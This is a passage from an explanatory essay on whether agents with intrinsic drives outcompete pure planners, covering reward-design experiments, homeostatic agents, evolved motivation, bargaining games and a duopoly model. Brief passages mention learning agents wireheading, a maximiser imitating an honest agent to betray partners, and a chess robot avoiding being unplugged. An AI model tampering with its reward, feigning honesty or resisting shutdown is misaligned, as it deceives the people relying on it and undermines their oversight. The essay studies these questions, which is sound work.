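where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second term, and repeating it after 100 steps earns almost the full β꜀. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the weights that led to the most worms, then compared the result with a bird that wanted only worms.

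| Steps the bird can plan ahead | Benefit of the best added reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, because the bird acts at random whatever it wants |
| 1 to 7 | Large; at some depths, worth at least as much as planning two steps further |
| 8 or 9 | None, because the bird can already find the best route to any worm |

The taste for variety helps because it keeps the bird moving through places it hasn't visited lately until a worm comes within range. Sorg and colleagues expect a similar pattern for other limits and environments, with the largest benefit when the limits are moderate. They also conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a goal different from its designer's. This would follow from the strategy-stealing argument, since an unlimited planner could find the useful behaviour without any drive.

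Planning further ahead removes only one kind of limit, though. In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and couldn't remember which corridors it had checked.

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Plans without a depth limit, wants only worms | 0.009 |
| The same planner, with a taste for variety | 74.5 |
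| Planner that also keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than two in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. The best reward gave variety nearly seven times as much weight as food. These results are the clearest evidence for drives, because the planner was already planning as deeply as it could. But a better model of the world helped even more, as the last row shows.

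A different drive helped with another weakness in the third experiment, where the middle of the grid was a dark room with two positions that the bird couldn't tell apart. The bird kept going in and coming out on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side some of the time. The best reward made it dislike places where its predictions had been going wrong, so it went around the room and ate 99% as many worms as the best agent that avoided the room, up from 15%.

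The researchers also put the bird in another environment, where a strong fan blocked the short route and the bird wrongly assumed it could push through. The reward that worked best for the dark room did almost as well as one designed for the fan, and so did a version with rounded weights. So a useful drive needn't be tuned exactly to one place.

In every experiment, the researchers found the drive by simulating many agents with different rewards and keeping the best. The bird benefited from a long search that it could never have run itself. Evolution may have done something similar for animals. This weakens the claim that drives avoid the need for computation, because much of the computation may have happened earlier. Still, starting with the answer could be a decisive advantage for an agent in a race.

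### Improving a forecast without changing the goal

A short-sighted planner may not need a new goal. Chess programs can't search to the end of most games, so they estimate how good the position is where they stop, but their goal is still only to win. Similarly, the bird could learn that the entrance to the right corridor is a promising place to be without having any taste for variety.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, compare the two solutions. They show that one kind of added reward is really an estimate of this sort. Let L(s) be the estimated value of being in situation s, and let γ be a number just below 1 by which the agent discounts each later step. If each step from s to s′ earns an extra γL(s′) − L(s), the terms in the middle of a plan cancel, and a plan of H steps from s₀ to s_H earns

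original reward + γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀).

Every plan starts from the same place, so the added reward can affect the choice between plans only through the estimate at the end. An agent with this reward seems to have a drive towards promising places, but the reward doesn't change what an unlimited planner would do. If the estimate is exactly right, it fully makes up for a limit on planning depth, provided the planner makes no other errors.

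Most real planners make errors because they examine only a sample of what might happen. Sorg and colleagues tested a planner that imagined only two possible outcomes for each action, in small mazes with eight pits where one move in five went wrong. Freely chosen rewards worked better than estimates of the value of the plan's final state, even when those estimates were exact. A freely chosen reward can steer the planner away from a dangerous stretch in the middle of a route, but an estimate of the final state's value is the same for any two routes that finish in the same place.

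With exact estimates at the end, a planner that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three steps ahead, because the extra steps added chances for error. Rewards also beat estimates in a version without failed moves, where the planner imagined 100 routes before each move. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) developed the same idea for Atari games, with a method that learns what bonus to add to the planner's reward.

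Designers also try to get the benefits of curiosity without letting it change what the agent ultimately does. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method that adjusts the rewards for exploration so that the best overall behaviour stays the same. In one test, the agent immediately settled on standing still, never explored and earned nothing. The adjusted rewards near the end of the longest runs could reach about 10¹⁹, enough to swamp everything else. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus didn't get stuck this way. The comparison shows that turning curiosity into a pure means can be difficult in practice, but the failure comes from one method's arithmetic and doesn't show that curiosity has to be a final goal.

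### Agents that stop when they have enough

The paperclip maker and the grower always prefer more of what they value, without limit. A homeostatic agent has several needs and acts when one of them moves outside an acceptable range. It might look for steel when its stock falls below 80 tonnes and stop at 120. A virtue-driven agent acts honestly or generously because it values acting that way, without first checking whether doing so leads to the best outcome. Both can plan how to meet a need or keep a promise, but neither has to choose every action to serve a single distant goal.

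Supporters of homeostatic agents argue that they make better partners because it is easier to predict when they will turn on you. If an agent that tries to keep 100 tonnes of steel has all of it, your mine is probably safe, but if it has only 60 tonnes, the mine is at risk. The paperclip maker might cooperate for decades and then betray you because a long calculation showed that it would gain 0.01% more paperclips. To know when this will happen, you would have to reproduce its forecast. If other agents prefer to trade with predictable partners, the homeostatic agent could gain more through cooperation than it loses by seeking only limited resources.

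A virtue-driven agent has a similar advantage. You can rely on its promise if you know it keeps promises, even if you know little about its plans. Drives can also work as commitments that change how opponents behave.

Critics doubt that homeostatic agents differ much from maximisers. An agent that wants to stay in balance has a reason to guard against future shortages, and the surest protection might be to control all of a resource it needs, such as steel, which would in effect make it a maximiser. An agent that responds only to present shortages is easier to predict, but also easier to defeat, because a rival can plan around it. Supporters reply that an agent can want its forecasts to stay within acceptable limits without wanting to minimise every risk.

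Another problem is that a maximiser could imitate a modest, honest agent and betray its partners only when a rare opportunity made that worthwhile. Its partners would then have no reason to prefer an agent that really was modest and honest, unless they could inspect the maximiser's motives. Supporters reply that imitation takes effort, but it might take very little if the maximiser has real homeostatic agents to copy and only has to watch for large opportunities.

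A homeostatic agent may also satisfy its needs in a way that does it no good. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports "wireheading", or tampering with the source of reward instead of doing the task, in learning agents of this kind. At each step, such an agent's internal reward is the amount by which its unmet need has fallen, so the total can't exceed the need it started with, which was 0.75 in these experiments. An agent that chose perfectly would therefore do the task if doing so could bring a total reward above 0.75. But an agent that learns imperfectly may not find that solution, and the limit doesn't always make the task the better choice, because the agent's needs may grow while it works.

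A paperclip maker that falsified its own paperclip count would stop competing for influence and leave its steel to others. If it cared about real paperclips, it would have no reason to falsify the count.

Even without tampering, an agent that stops at 120 tonnes of steel will have a shrinking share as the total grows. An agent that tried to hold a third of all the steel could avoid this, but it would still not dominate by the definition used here, because its share would never rise. Easier cooperation may help homeostatic agents survive, but to dominate, one of them would have to need an ever larger share, which would give its neighbours less reason to trust it.

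### Habits as tools

The paperclip maker can get many of the benefits of a drive by adopting a habit. It might decide to pick up any steel within reach without thinking, review that policy occasionally, and drop it when it stops helping. Between reviews it would behave like the hoarder, and would fail the useless-steel test. It can also copy a habit from a rival without knowing why it works, as Taylor's coalition copies its opponent's policy.

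The difficulty is knowing when to review the habit. Suppose that a review uses up 2 tonnes of steel. On any given day there is one chance in a thousand that the world changes and the habit begins to lose 10 tonnes a day, and this continues until the paperclip maker notices and finds a better habit. If it reviews the habit every n days, its average daily loss is about

2/n + (1/1000) × 10 × n/2.

The first term is the steel used in reviews, and the second is the loss from noticing changes late. The total is smallest when n is 20, at about 0.2 tonnes a day. Over 1,000 days, the paperclip maker would lose about 200 tonnes. The hoarder never reviews and would lose about 3,700 tonnes on average. But if the world happened not to change, the paperclip maker would still have used 100 tonnes on reviews, and the hoarder would have lost nothing.

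The hoarder's advantage is largest in a stable world, where its drive stays useful and reviewing it gains nothing. A planner that knew the world was stable would stop reviewing, but it has to learn this first. It also has to estimate how often things change and how much a bad habit would lose it, which takes more computation. *From Grind to Grasp* mentions rational metareasoning, the study of how an agent should choose what to compute. An agent can't work out the perfect amount of thinking before every thought, so at some point it has to rely on a rule it doesn't question.

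Some habits are also hard to test. If the paperclip maker explores for a year and finds nothing, it may have wasted its time or just been unlucky. A short-sighted planner needs a useful habit because it can't see far enough ahead to know what the habit is good for, and it could drop the habit for the same reason. A final drive would protect it from this mistake. The hoarder has the opposite problem of keeping its habit even when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

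The reply to Vendrov therefore refutes the claim that planners must lose to agents with drives. A planner can seek novelty, follow habits and copy successful rivals, and it can stop when circumstances change. The reply doesn't show that planners with limited abilities will always find the right habit in time, or keep it for long enough. The experiments with the bird suggest that drives will matter less as planners improve, but planning eight steps ahead was enough for the bird because nothing else on the grid was planning against it. In a contest, the paperclip maker would have to predict rivals who were also becoming better planners, so the number of steps it needed to plan ahead might grow as fast as the number it could.

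## What evolved motivation shows

Natural selection has acted on motives for far longer than any computer experiment has run, and in animals that competed with real rivals. In principle, it could have produced animals that wanted only descendants and planned how to have them. Instead, animals want food, warmth and sex, and people still want these things even though they can plan. This looks like evidence against the paperclip maker's design, because if pure planning worked better, we might expect to find some pure planners in nature.

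But the inference works only if selection favoured animals with drives over competent planners, and there is little sign that competent planners were ever among the variants it acted on.

### Why selection produces drives

An animal gets its genes before it has to deal with any situation. The genes can make it respond to things its ancestors encountered repeatedly, such as the smell of ripe fruit, but they can't encode where this year's fruit is.

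The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides concluded in 1992 that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors, or their relatives, to reproduce. Selection affects which features become common. Those features then produce behaviour in whatever circumstances the animal meets, without any check on whether a particular act today will lead to more offspring.

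Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman who puts salt on her eggs. They would ask how her liking for salt works, and how it matched the need for salt and the chances of finding it in the Pleistocene, the ice-age period in which much of human evolution took place. It would be strange to ask how salting her eggs increases her number of descendants.

They accept that some adaptations work by pursuing goals, but expect those goals to be things like staying warm or protecting an infant. They think a goal like having as many offspring as possible probably can't be built into any computational system. That seems too strong, since a person can understand the goal and could decide to adopt it. It is easier to see why genes don't supply it. Humans have only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, and the detectors genes build seem crude. There is some evidence that people are born with a face detector, but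 it responds to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Mice have a detector for approaching birds that responds to a dark blob growing larger overhead. A detector for great-grandchildren would be much harder to build.

One critic thought that Tooby and Cosmides had confused two levels of explanation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, only executes instructions, but that is how it tries to win. Perhaps animals likewise try to maximise their fitness by executing adaptations. But Deep Blue and animals differ in new situations. Deep Blue can work out which moves would help it win from a position it has never encountered. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when a car approaches because this protected its ancestors from predators, and it can't work out what the car will do.

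### When it helps to enjoy eating

Most animals, then, couldn't have planned for descendants. But even an animal that makes forecasts may do better if it also has drives. In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Samuelson and Swinkels asked why people value things like food and sex at all when evolutionary success depends only on descendants.

In their model, an animal has to decide whether to take an opportunity to eat. It will survive long enough to reproduce with probability p if it eats, and with probability q if it doesn't. It doesn't know either number. It has only rough clues, such as whether a rival is guarding the food or whether a drought has made it dangerous to go hungry, and it turns these into estimates p̂ and q̂. Success is worth 1 to the animal and failure is worth 0. It may also get some enjoyment, y, from eating itself, so it eats if

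p̂ + y > q̂.

Selection favours the value of y that leads to the most successes. This value satisfies

E[p − q | q̂ − p̂ = y] = 0,

where E is the average over all the situations in which the two estimates differ by y. In other words, the animal should be undecided in exactly those cases where eating makes no difference on average. If it already judges close calls correctly, the best y is zero and it has no need to enjoy food.

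The crucial assumption is that the animal interprets both kinds of clue in the same way, even if one is much more reliable than the other. In one example, it can tell exactly how safe it is to eat, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Going hungry always gives it one chance in three of success, but the animal doesn't know this, and its clue about q is a random number between 0 and 1. The best y is then 1/3, and the success rates work out as follows:

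| Animal | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Always eats | 50.0% |
| Weighs the clues, gets no enjoyment from food | 50.0% |
| Weighs the clues, enjoys food to the best degree | 52.5% |
| Knows the true odds, gets no enjoyment from food | 55.6% |

The animal that weighs the clues without enjoying food does no better than one that eats everything, because one of its two clues is worthless. Enjoying food makes up for a little less than half of what it loses by not knowing the true odds, so knowing them would be better still. Samuelson and Swinkels show that, generally in their model, an agent that fully understood the world would do strictly better if it cared only about descendants.

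They also explain why selection rarely produces an animal like the one in the last row. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and if this helps, the mutation will spread, however complicated the reason. An inborn understanding of vitamin A would require vastly more trial and error. Similarly, mutations can easily strengthen sexual desire, but they would have much more difficulty producing someone born knowing that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth. Animals would struggle to learn such things for themselves. The economist Arthur Robson points out that an animal that cared only about descendants would have too few of them to learn from.

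This is good evidence for drives in agents that misjudge their situation, though most of the agents in the table weigh outcomes before they act. The model mainly supports having a planner value some means for their own sake, and leads to something like the hoarder only at the extreme. The best drive gets stronger as an animal's own judgement gets less informative, until no belief the animal could form would overrule it. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. We are unlikely ever to have reliable information that we should not blink.

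The best drive can also depend on the animal's situation. A hunter usually knows something about the dangers of a particular hunt, but much less about whether he can safely leave a steak uneaten. In one of the paper's examples, eating has the same average value in two situations, but the best drive to eat is three times as strong in the one where the animal's information is less useful. If that situation is a meal already on the table and the other is a hunt, this could explain why a steak is harder to resist when we can smell it.

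It is hard to learn about a danger from experience if it gives no warning before it kills. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp that may contain poisonous snakes. If it does, each visit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and visitors who aren't bitten notice nothing. A person would have about a 61% chance of surviving 500 crossings of a swamp with snakes, so 500 safe crossings are only weak evidence that it has none. Their other example is a poisonous mushroom that kills twice as often but makes those who survive ill, so one meal is usually enough to learn that it is dangerous. This difference may be why most people fear snakes, even after hearing that a particular swamp has none, while few people fear mushrooms. A planner that could learn from other people's deaths would have less need for the fear.

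### A squirrel's nuts and a farmer's grain

The model assumes that the world stays the same after selection has established a drive. A change in the world would affect a squirrel that buries nuts every autumn by instinct differently from a farmer who stores grain because he expects a winter.

Suppose a squirrel and a farmer both normally store enough food for a 100-day winter. If winters shorten to 60 days, the squirrel keeps burying as many nuts, whereas the farmer can store less the next year and use the land for something else. If winters lengthen to 120 days, many squirrels will starve. The farmer may starve too, but if he survives the first long winter, he will store more before the second. A real squirrel may adjust to cues such as temperature, but only if its ancestors evolved a response to them.

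The squirrel can do better when the danger is rare. Suppose one winter in 50 lasts so long that only animals and people with an extra store of food survive it. Gathering the extra store carries a 1% risk of a fatal accident each year, but it is worth doing because it removes a 2% risk. A farmer with 20 years of experience has about a two-thirds chance of never having seen such a winter, so he may decide the extra work is pointless. Squirrels that buried extra nuts left more descendants, so today's squirrels bury them without needing evidence of the danger.

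Samuelson and Swinkels draw a similar contrast between hunting and famine. When migration routes change within a few years, hunters can see it and adjust. People can't learn the risk of famine from experience, even if it stays the same for a very long time, because a famine may follow generations of plenty. On this account, selection should leave hunting largely to judgement and give appetite more control over eating.

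Now suppose the climate changes, so that the very long winter comes only once in 200 years. Gathering the extra nuts now kills twice as many squirrels as it saves. If one squirrel in 1,000 lacks the urge to gather them, and each generation lasts a year, it will take nearly 1,400 generations for half of all squirrels to lack it. The farmer couldn't detect this change from his own experience either. But if he had very old records, or understood why the winters were changing, he could change his plans in a single autumn.

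If squirrels bury far more food than an ordinary winter requires, that is some evidence that winters are occasionally harsher. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest treating our own urges as evidence too. Cravings during pregnancy may indicate nutrients that the baby needs, even if the mother doesn't know what they are. The urge to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter is a less useful guide for someone who can buy food all winter.

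Other human drives have outlasted the conditions that produced them. A strong liking for sweet and fatty food was useful when people often came close to starving. Addictive drugs stimulate the brain's reward system without providing the benefits that once came with the reward. Selection may already be partly correcting this, since a gene that makes alcohol less attractive has spread in some populations, but such corrections take generations.

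People can respond much sooner than that because they can plan, but knowing that a drive is out of date doesn't make it go away. Someone who knows that cashews will spoil her dinner may find it easier to put the bowl in the pantry than to sit next to it and resist. She is using a plan to control a drive she can't switch off. The paperclip maker would not have to do this with a habit it had adopted deliberately.

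The squirrel is still much better off with an instinct that sometimes misfires than with none, because it can't farm or keep records.

### Why people seek power and try to stay alive

Humans have drives and can plan, and they have gained far more influence than any other species. This counts in favour of planning only if planning, rather than the drives, was responsible.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that this is hard to determine. People earn and save money partly because they can think of uses for it, so it is natural to expect an intelligent machine to gather resources for the same reason. But evolution has also given people many useful short-term drives, including a drive towards power itself. And humans did not need a plan spanning centuries to conquer the world, because it was enough for many individuals to expand their own influence slightly, by making a better tool or exploring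 a little further.

His point weakens the case for instrumental convergence, because human ambition may be poor evidence that planners seek power as a means. It equally weakens the claim that drives explain human success. The useless-steel test could show whether someone wants power only for its uses, since such a person should lose interest when it no longer has any. But power nearly always has some further use, so people rarely face the test.

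Ngo also notes that some people try to influence what will happen centuries from now, although selection never significantly favoured caring about events that far away. These people now have goals that require long-term planning, whatever drives they started with.

The same difficulty arises even with the desire to stay alive. One AI safety researcher described two ways a person might come to have this desire. Evolution may have given her drives that make her value being alive for its own sake, so that if you asked her why, she would say she just loves it. Or she may have worked out during her lifetime that she has to be alive to do the other things she cares about, the same reasoning that leads Omohundro's chess robot to avoid being unplugged.

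Another researcher replied that the wish to avoid death must be mostly learned, since babies have no concept of death. The first researcher accepted this and changed the example to avoiding injury. Pain gives people an inborn reason to avoid injury, but an athlete may also turn down a dangerous outing because she has an important game on Sunday. She can have both motives at once, and her staying home doesn't show which was stronger.

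They continued to disagree about how many human drives are inborn. The second researcher thought children are born with a general drive to learn about and control their surroundings, and come to want social status because other people's opinions affect what they can do. The first thought people have a separate inborn drive for status. He gave money as a clearer example of a learned desire, since he likes having it only because of his experience of what it can buy. He also pointed to revenge, which is hard to explain as means-end reasoning because people sometimes pursue it even when it destroys everything else they want.

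If the second researcher is right, much of human ambition comes from something like the grower's motive, a general desire for control that people have before they have any use for control. This would show that the motive is a good way for evolution to start off an ignorant infant. An agent that already understood why control was useful would need the motive less.

### People who don't want children

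Good planners who don't want children do lose one evolutionary contest, which is reproduction. With reliable contraception, they will have no descendants, however well their lives go by their own standards, while people who want children for their own sake will probably have some. Before reliable contraception, sexual desire led to children whether or not people wanted them, so wanting children mattered less.

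Two hypothetical groups start at equal size. Couples in the first group want children and have 2.5 on average, while couples in the second have other priorities and have 1.5. If children always share their parents' attitude, the first group will be about 165 times larger than the second after ten generations. If one child in five adopts the other group's attitude, the first group's share of the population will level off at about 66%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on whether children inherit their parents' desire for children, through genes or upbringing.

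Hanson expects selection to take this much further. In *On Evolved Values*, he argues that our descendants, whether biological or artificial, should eventually value having more descendants in a simple and abstract way, as long as their environments allow enough selection. Unlike the hoarder, they would want descendants directly, rather than the food and sex that used to lead to them, and they could plan for the distant future. If Hanson is right, selection may eventually replace many of our drives with a final goal that planning can serve.

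The childless planner knows how to have children but chooses not to because descendants wouldn't help her get what she wants, so planning isn't why she loses. A paperclip maker that needed a million copies of itself to keep its share of the steel would make them, even if it took no pleasure in doing so. The strategy-stealing argument covers only agents whose goals require future influence, so it doesn't apply to someone whose goals don't extend beyond her own life.

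Christiano accepted a limit of this kind in the discussion of his assumption. He suggested considering only people's long-term preferences. Someone who cares less than average about the long term then counts for less, so an unaligned AI that cares more may gain a one-time advantage. After that, he thought, strategy-stealing would work as before.

Wei Dai called this "too glib". If people would wish on reflection that they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. The loss may also recur. In the example where one child in five changes attitude, every generation includes new people who don't particularly want descendants, so that group has repeated losses, which the newcomers partly replace.

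Having more descendants is also different from having more influence. A childless person might found a company or leave her fortune to a cause that lasts for centuries, while a couple with ten children might have no effect on what those children do. By the definition of dominance in this debate, the childless person could be more dominant than the couple.

A fairer contest would pit a parent who simply loves children against a planner who wants as many descendants as possible. The planner could study which choices lead to the most surviving grandchildren, or donate sperm to every fertility clinic that would accept him. He could probably have far more descendants than the average parent. Very few people try this, which suggests that very few have his goal.

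## When an agent's values help it in conflict and bargaining

In a conflict, each side decides what to do partly by forecasting what the other will do, which depends on what the other wants. Two agents can therefore plan equally well and have the same options, yet end up with very different shares of what they're competing for because of their values. By contrast, a man who wants as many descendants as possible doesn't usually have an opponent trying to predict him.

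### Wei Dai's button game

Wei Dai invented a small game to show how this can happen. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. Surrendering gives B the prize. If A passes, B gets the same three options with the roles reversed. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

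| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would prefer to win but can accept a victory for B, while B considers a victory for A as bad as a disaster for both.

The way to solve the game is to start with the last decision. If B gets the button, pressing it is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, and its own options are worth:

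- **Press:** 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- **Pass, after which B presses:** 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- **Surrender:** 2

So A surrenders, and B wins without anyone touching the button.

Now suppose B's victory is worth 0 to A instead of 2. Passing and surrendering become worthless to A, while pressing is still worth 1.8. A presses, wins 60% of the time, and never lets B win. A's skill and options haven't changed, so A lost the original game because of its milder preferences.

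Mild preferences do no harm if both players have them:

| Who can live with the other's victory | What happens | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | A surrenders | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | Both pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only B | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Neither | A presses | 60% | 0% | 40% |

B also needs A to know how hostile B is. If A wrongly thought that B could tolerate losing, A would pass. B would then press the button and win only 60% of the time.

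Taylor's proofs don't cover this game because they require a fixed total, and pressing the button can destroy the prize. One AI safety researcher replied to Dai that, with a few exceptions such as vacuum decay, the real contest would be close to fixed-sum once developers had solved alignment, at least for people who care mainly about long-run resources. The researcher also expected negotiation to be fairly easy. Dai answered that the strategy-stealing argument fails even if negotiation is easy. In his game, nobody takes the risk and no other outcome would be better for both players, but the more cautious player still gets nothing.

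### Threats, recklessness and scruples

An agent with more to lose is easier to threaten. Suppose an attacker demands 15 tonnes of steel from a neighbour and says it will otherwise start a fire with a one-in-five chance of destroying everything on the planet. A paperclip maker with 50 tonnes would lose 10 tonnes on average from the fire, so it refuses. A guardian with the same 50 tonnes also values the safety of the planet's inhabitants as much as 500 tonnes of steel. To the guardian, the fire would be as bad as losing 110 tonnes, so it would hand over all 50 if the attacker asked for them.

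The threat is most convincing from an agent that doesn't mind the fire. The guardian can't easily make this threat, because everyone knows the guardian would hate to carry it out. An attacker that wants to keep its own steel has a similar problem, since starting the fire after a refusal would only put that steel at risk.

Recklessness can also raise an agent's share in an ordinary race. Dai describes two players who each own half a galaxy and compete for a second one. They lose whatever they spend on the race, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what each has spent. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A finishes with

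(½ − a) + a/(a + b).

Each does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy, so each is left with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to share, each could have had a whole galaxy.

Now suppose A counts each unit it spends as only half a unit lost. A will spend about 0.44 of a galaxy and B about 0.22. A gets two thirds of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.72 of a galaxy, while B finishes with 0.61. Undervaluing its losses leaves A slightly poorer than in the previous case, but raises its share of the remaining resources from 50% to 54%.

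An agent can be reckless without any special drive. Dai mentions that, because of the physics of black holes, a large amount of matter might be worth disproportionately more than a small one. If the value of matter rose with the square of its amount, two planners with 50 tonnes each would both rather gamble for all 100 tonnes than keep what they had, as long as each had more than one chance in four of winning.

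Scruples rule out some strategies. An agent that won't lie can't bluff, and may not be able to keep a secret. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, illustrate this with a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that knows the castle's strength will leave a strong one alone and destroy a weak one, but an attacker that doesn't know will only raid the surrounding fields.

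A defender that everyone knows to be honest will say so when its castle is strong, so if the defender says nothing, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak. The attacker learns nothing from a known liar, because it ignores whatever the liar says. If losing the castle is as bad as losing 100 tonnes of steel and a raid destroys 20 tonnes, the honest defender loses 50 tonnes on average and the liar loses 20. Honesty would be better only if the raid destroyed more than 50 tonnes. Honesty is much more useful when an agent needs someone to believe a promise.

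### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that emotions can help people by stopping them from acting on cool calculation. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins 2012) describes the two main cases. Guilt can stop someone from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger can make someone punish a cheat even when they lose more by punishing than they recover.

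Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing 10 tonnes of steel from a neighbour, who would have to use up 15 tonnes to get it back. A calculating neighbour would let the steel go, so the thief takes it. But if the neighbour would be angry enough to use the 15 tonnes anyway, a thief who knows this leaves the steel alone. The anger is useful because it deters the theft, so the neighbour never has to act on it. If the thief doesn't know about it, the neighbour ends up losing 15 tonnes instead of 10. Deterrence may be why people sometimes pursue revenge at the expense of everything else they want.

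Guilt works in a similar way for promises. A lender can give a borrower 10 tonnes of steel, which the borrower can turn into 30. The borrower promises to return 15 but could keep all 30. If the lender expects a purely calculating borrower to do that, it won't make the loan, and the borrower will gain nothing. A borrower whose guilt would make it repay gets the loan and ends up with 15 tonnes.

But the lender has to be able to recognise this borrower. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. Where people need to trust one another, though, being known as a blusher can be a great advantage. If honest and dishonest borrowers looked the same, the lender would make loans only while more than two thirds of borrowers were honest. Dishonest borrowers would gain 30 tonnes from each loan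 and honest ones 15, so selection would favour the dishonest until lending stopped.

The philosophers Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, ask how much of Frank's theory is left if one rejects the game theory behind it. One difficulty is that a borrower in the loan example who would feel bad enough about cheating prefers to repay, so it is a little odd to say that guilt stops it from doing what it wants. But whether or not we call guilt a commitment, the borrower does better because it has different preferences and the lender can see them.

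### A firm that likes to sell

A driven agent can gain the same kind of advantage over a rival in a market. Suppose that two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. The price in dollars is 12 minus the number of units they produce between them. If firm 1 produces q₁ units and firm 2 produces q₂, firm 1 earns

(12 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

A firm that wants only profit does best by subtracting its rival's output from 12 and producing half the result. If both firms want only profit, each produces 4 units, the price is $4, and each earns $16.

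Now suppose that firm 1 enjoys selling for its own sake and values each unit it sells at an extra $3. This is a final value on means, so firm 1 still plans as well as its rival. Its best output is now half the difference between 15 and the rival's output. The rival can see this and expects firm 1 to produce more, so it cuts its own production. Firm 1 settles at 6 units and the rival at 3, with a price of $3. Firm 1 earns $18 and the rival $9, not counting the pleasure firm 1 takes in selling.

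A profit-maximising firm could announce that it would produce 6 units, but its rival would have no reason to believe it, because if the rival cut back to 3, the profit-maximiser would do better by producing 4.5 and earning $20.25. The driven firm will produce 6 because it wants to.

A stronger drive isn't always more profitable:

| Extra value per unit | Driven firm produces | Rival produces | Driven firm earns | Rival earns | Driven firm's share of profits |
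|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $16 | $16 | 50% |
| $3 | 6 | 3 | $18 | $9 | 67% |
| $6 | 8 | 2 | $16 | $4 | 80% |
| $9 | 10 | 1 | $10 | $1 | 91% |

The driven firm earns the most against this rival when its drive is worth an extra $3, and above $6 it earns less than it would with no drive. Its share keeps rising, however, because each increase hurts the rival more. The firm in the bottom row is therefore the most dominant by the definition used in this debate, even though it earns less than either firm would if both were ordinary.

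If both firms value sales at an extra $3, each produces 5 units and earns only $10. But each firm earns more with the drive, making $18 instead of $16 if the other firm lacks it and $10 instead of $9 if the other has it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by having the drive, but both earn less when both have it than when neither does.

### When the rival can't see the drive

Suppose that firm 1 values each sale at an extra $3 but its rival doesn't know this. The rival still produces 4 units, expecting firm 1 to do the same. Firm 1 produces 5.5, the price falls to $2.50, and firm 1 earns $13.75 instead of the $16 it would have earned without the drive. The rival earns $10.

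Whether the hidden drive is a disadvantage depends on whom the driven firm has to beat. In a large population of firms that meet in random pairs, nearly all the profit-maximisers meet each other and earn $16. The driven firm earns $13.75, so if more profitable firms grow faster, it will shrink relative to the population. It badly hurts the rival it meets, but that rival is only a tiny part of the competition. Even with four firms, the other three average $14, which is more than the driven firm earns.

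If there are only two firms, the driven firm gets about 58% of all the profits, so it gains on its only rival even though it earns less than it would without the drive. A contest between two AI systems for control of the world could be more like this two-firm case than like a market with thousands of firms.

But the rival can see the price, so it may soon work out that firm 1 is producing more. Suppose that each month both firms choose the best response to what the other produced the month before. After firm 1 produces 5.5 units, the rival cuts its output from 4 to 3.25, and within a few more months the firms' outputs are very close to 6 and 3. The rival only has to expect firm 1's high output to continue, even if it doesn't know that firm 1 enjoys selling.

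A patient profit-maximiser could copy the driven firm by producing 6 units every month until its rival gave way. It would then earn the same $18 a month, and its patience would let it forgo the brief gain from cutting back to 4.5. This is strategy-stealing in the ordinary sense. It becomes less reliable if both firms know when the contest will end, because the rival can expect the imitator to cut back in the last month and may doubt its resolve before then. It may also fail against a rival that thinks the high output is a bluff and waits for it to stop. The driven firm's advantage is therefore greatest when contests are short and its rival can see what it wants before they start.

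### What economists have proved about drives

The market is one of many examples. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel prove in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that when players can see each other's preferences, some distortion of a player's goals raises that player's real payoff in almost every game of a broad class. A distortion is anything that makes a player want something other than its real payoff, such as altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status.

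The proof separates two effects of a distortion. It changes what the player does, and it changes how others respond. A player who is already doing what is best for its real payoff loses very little from a small change in its own behaviour, for the same reason that someone standing on a hilltop hardly descends by taking one step. The response of the others has no such reason to be small. In the market, a firm that values each sale at an extra *e* dollars earns

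16 − e²/4 if its rival doesn't know,
16 + 4e/3 − 2e²/9 if its rival does.

A drive worth 30 cents a unit therefore loses the firm about 2 cents if it is hidden from the rival, but gains the firm 38 cents if the rival sees it.

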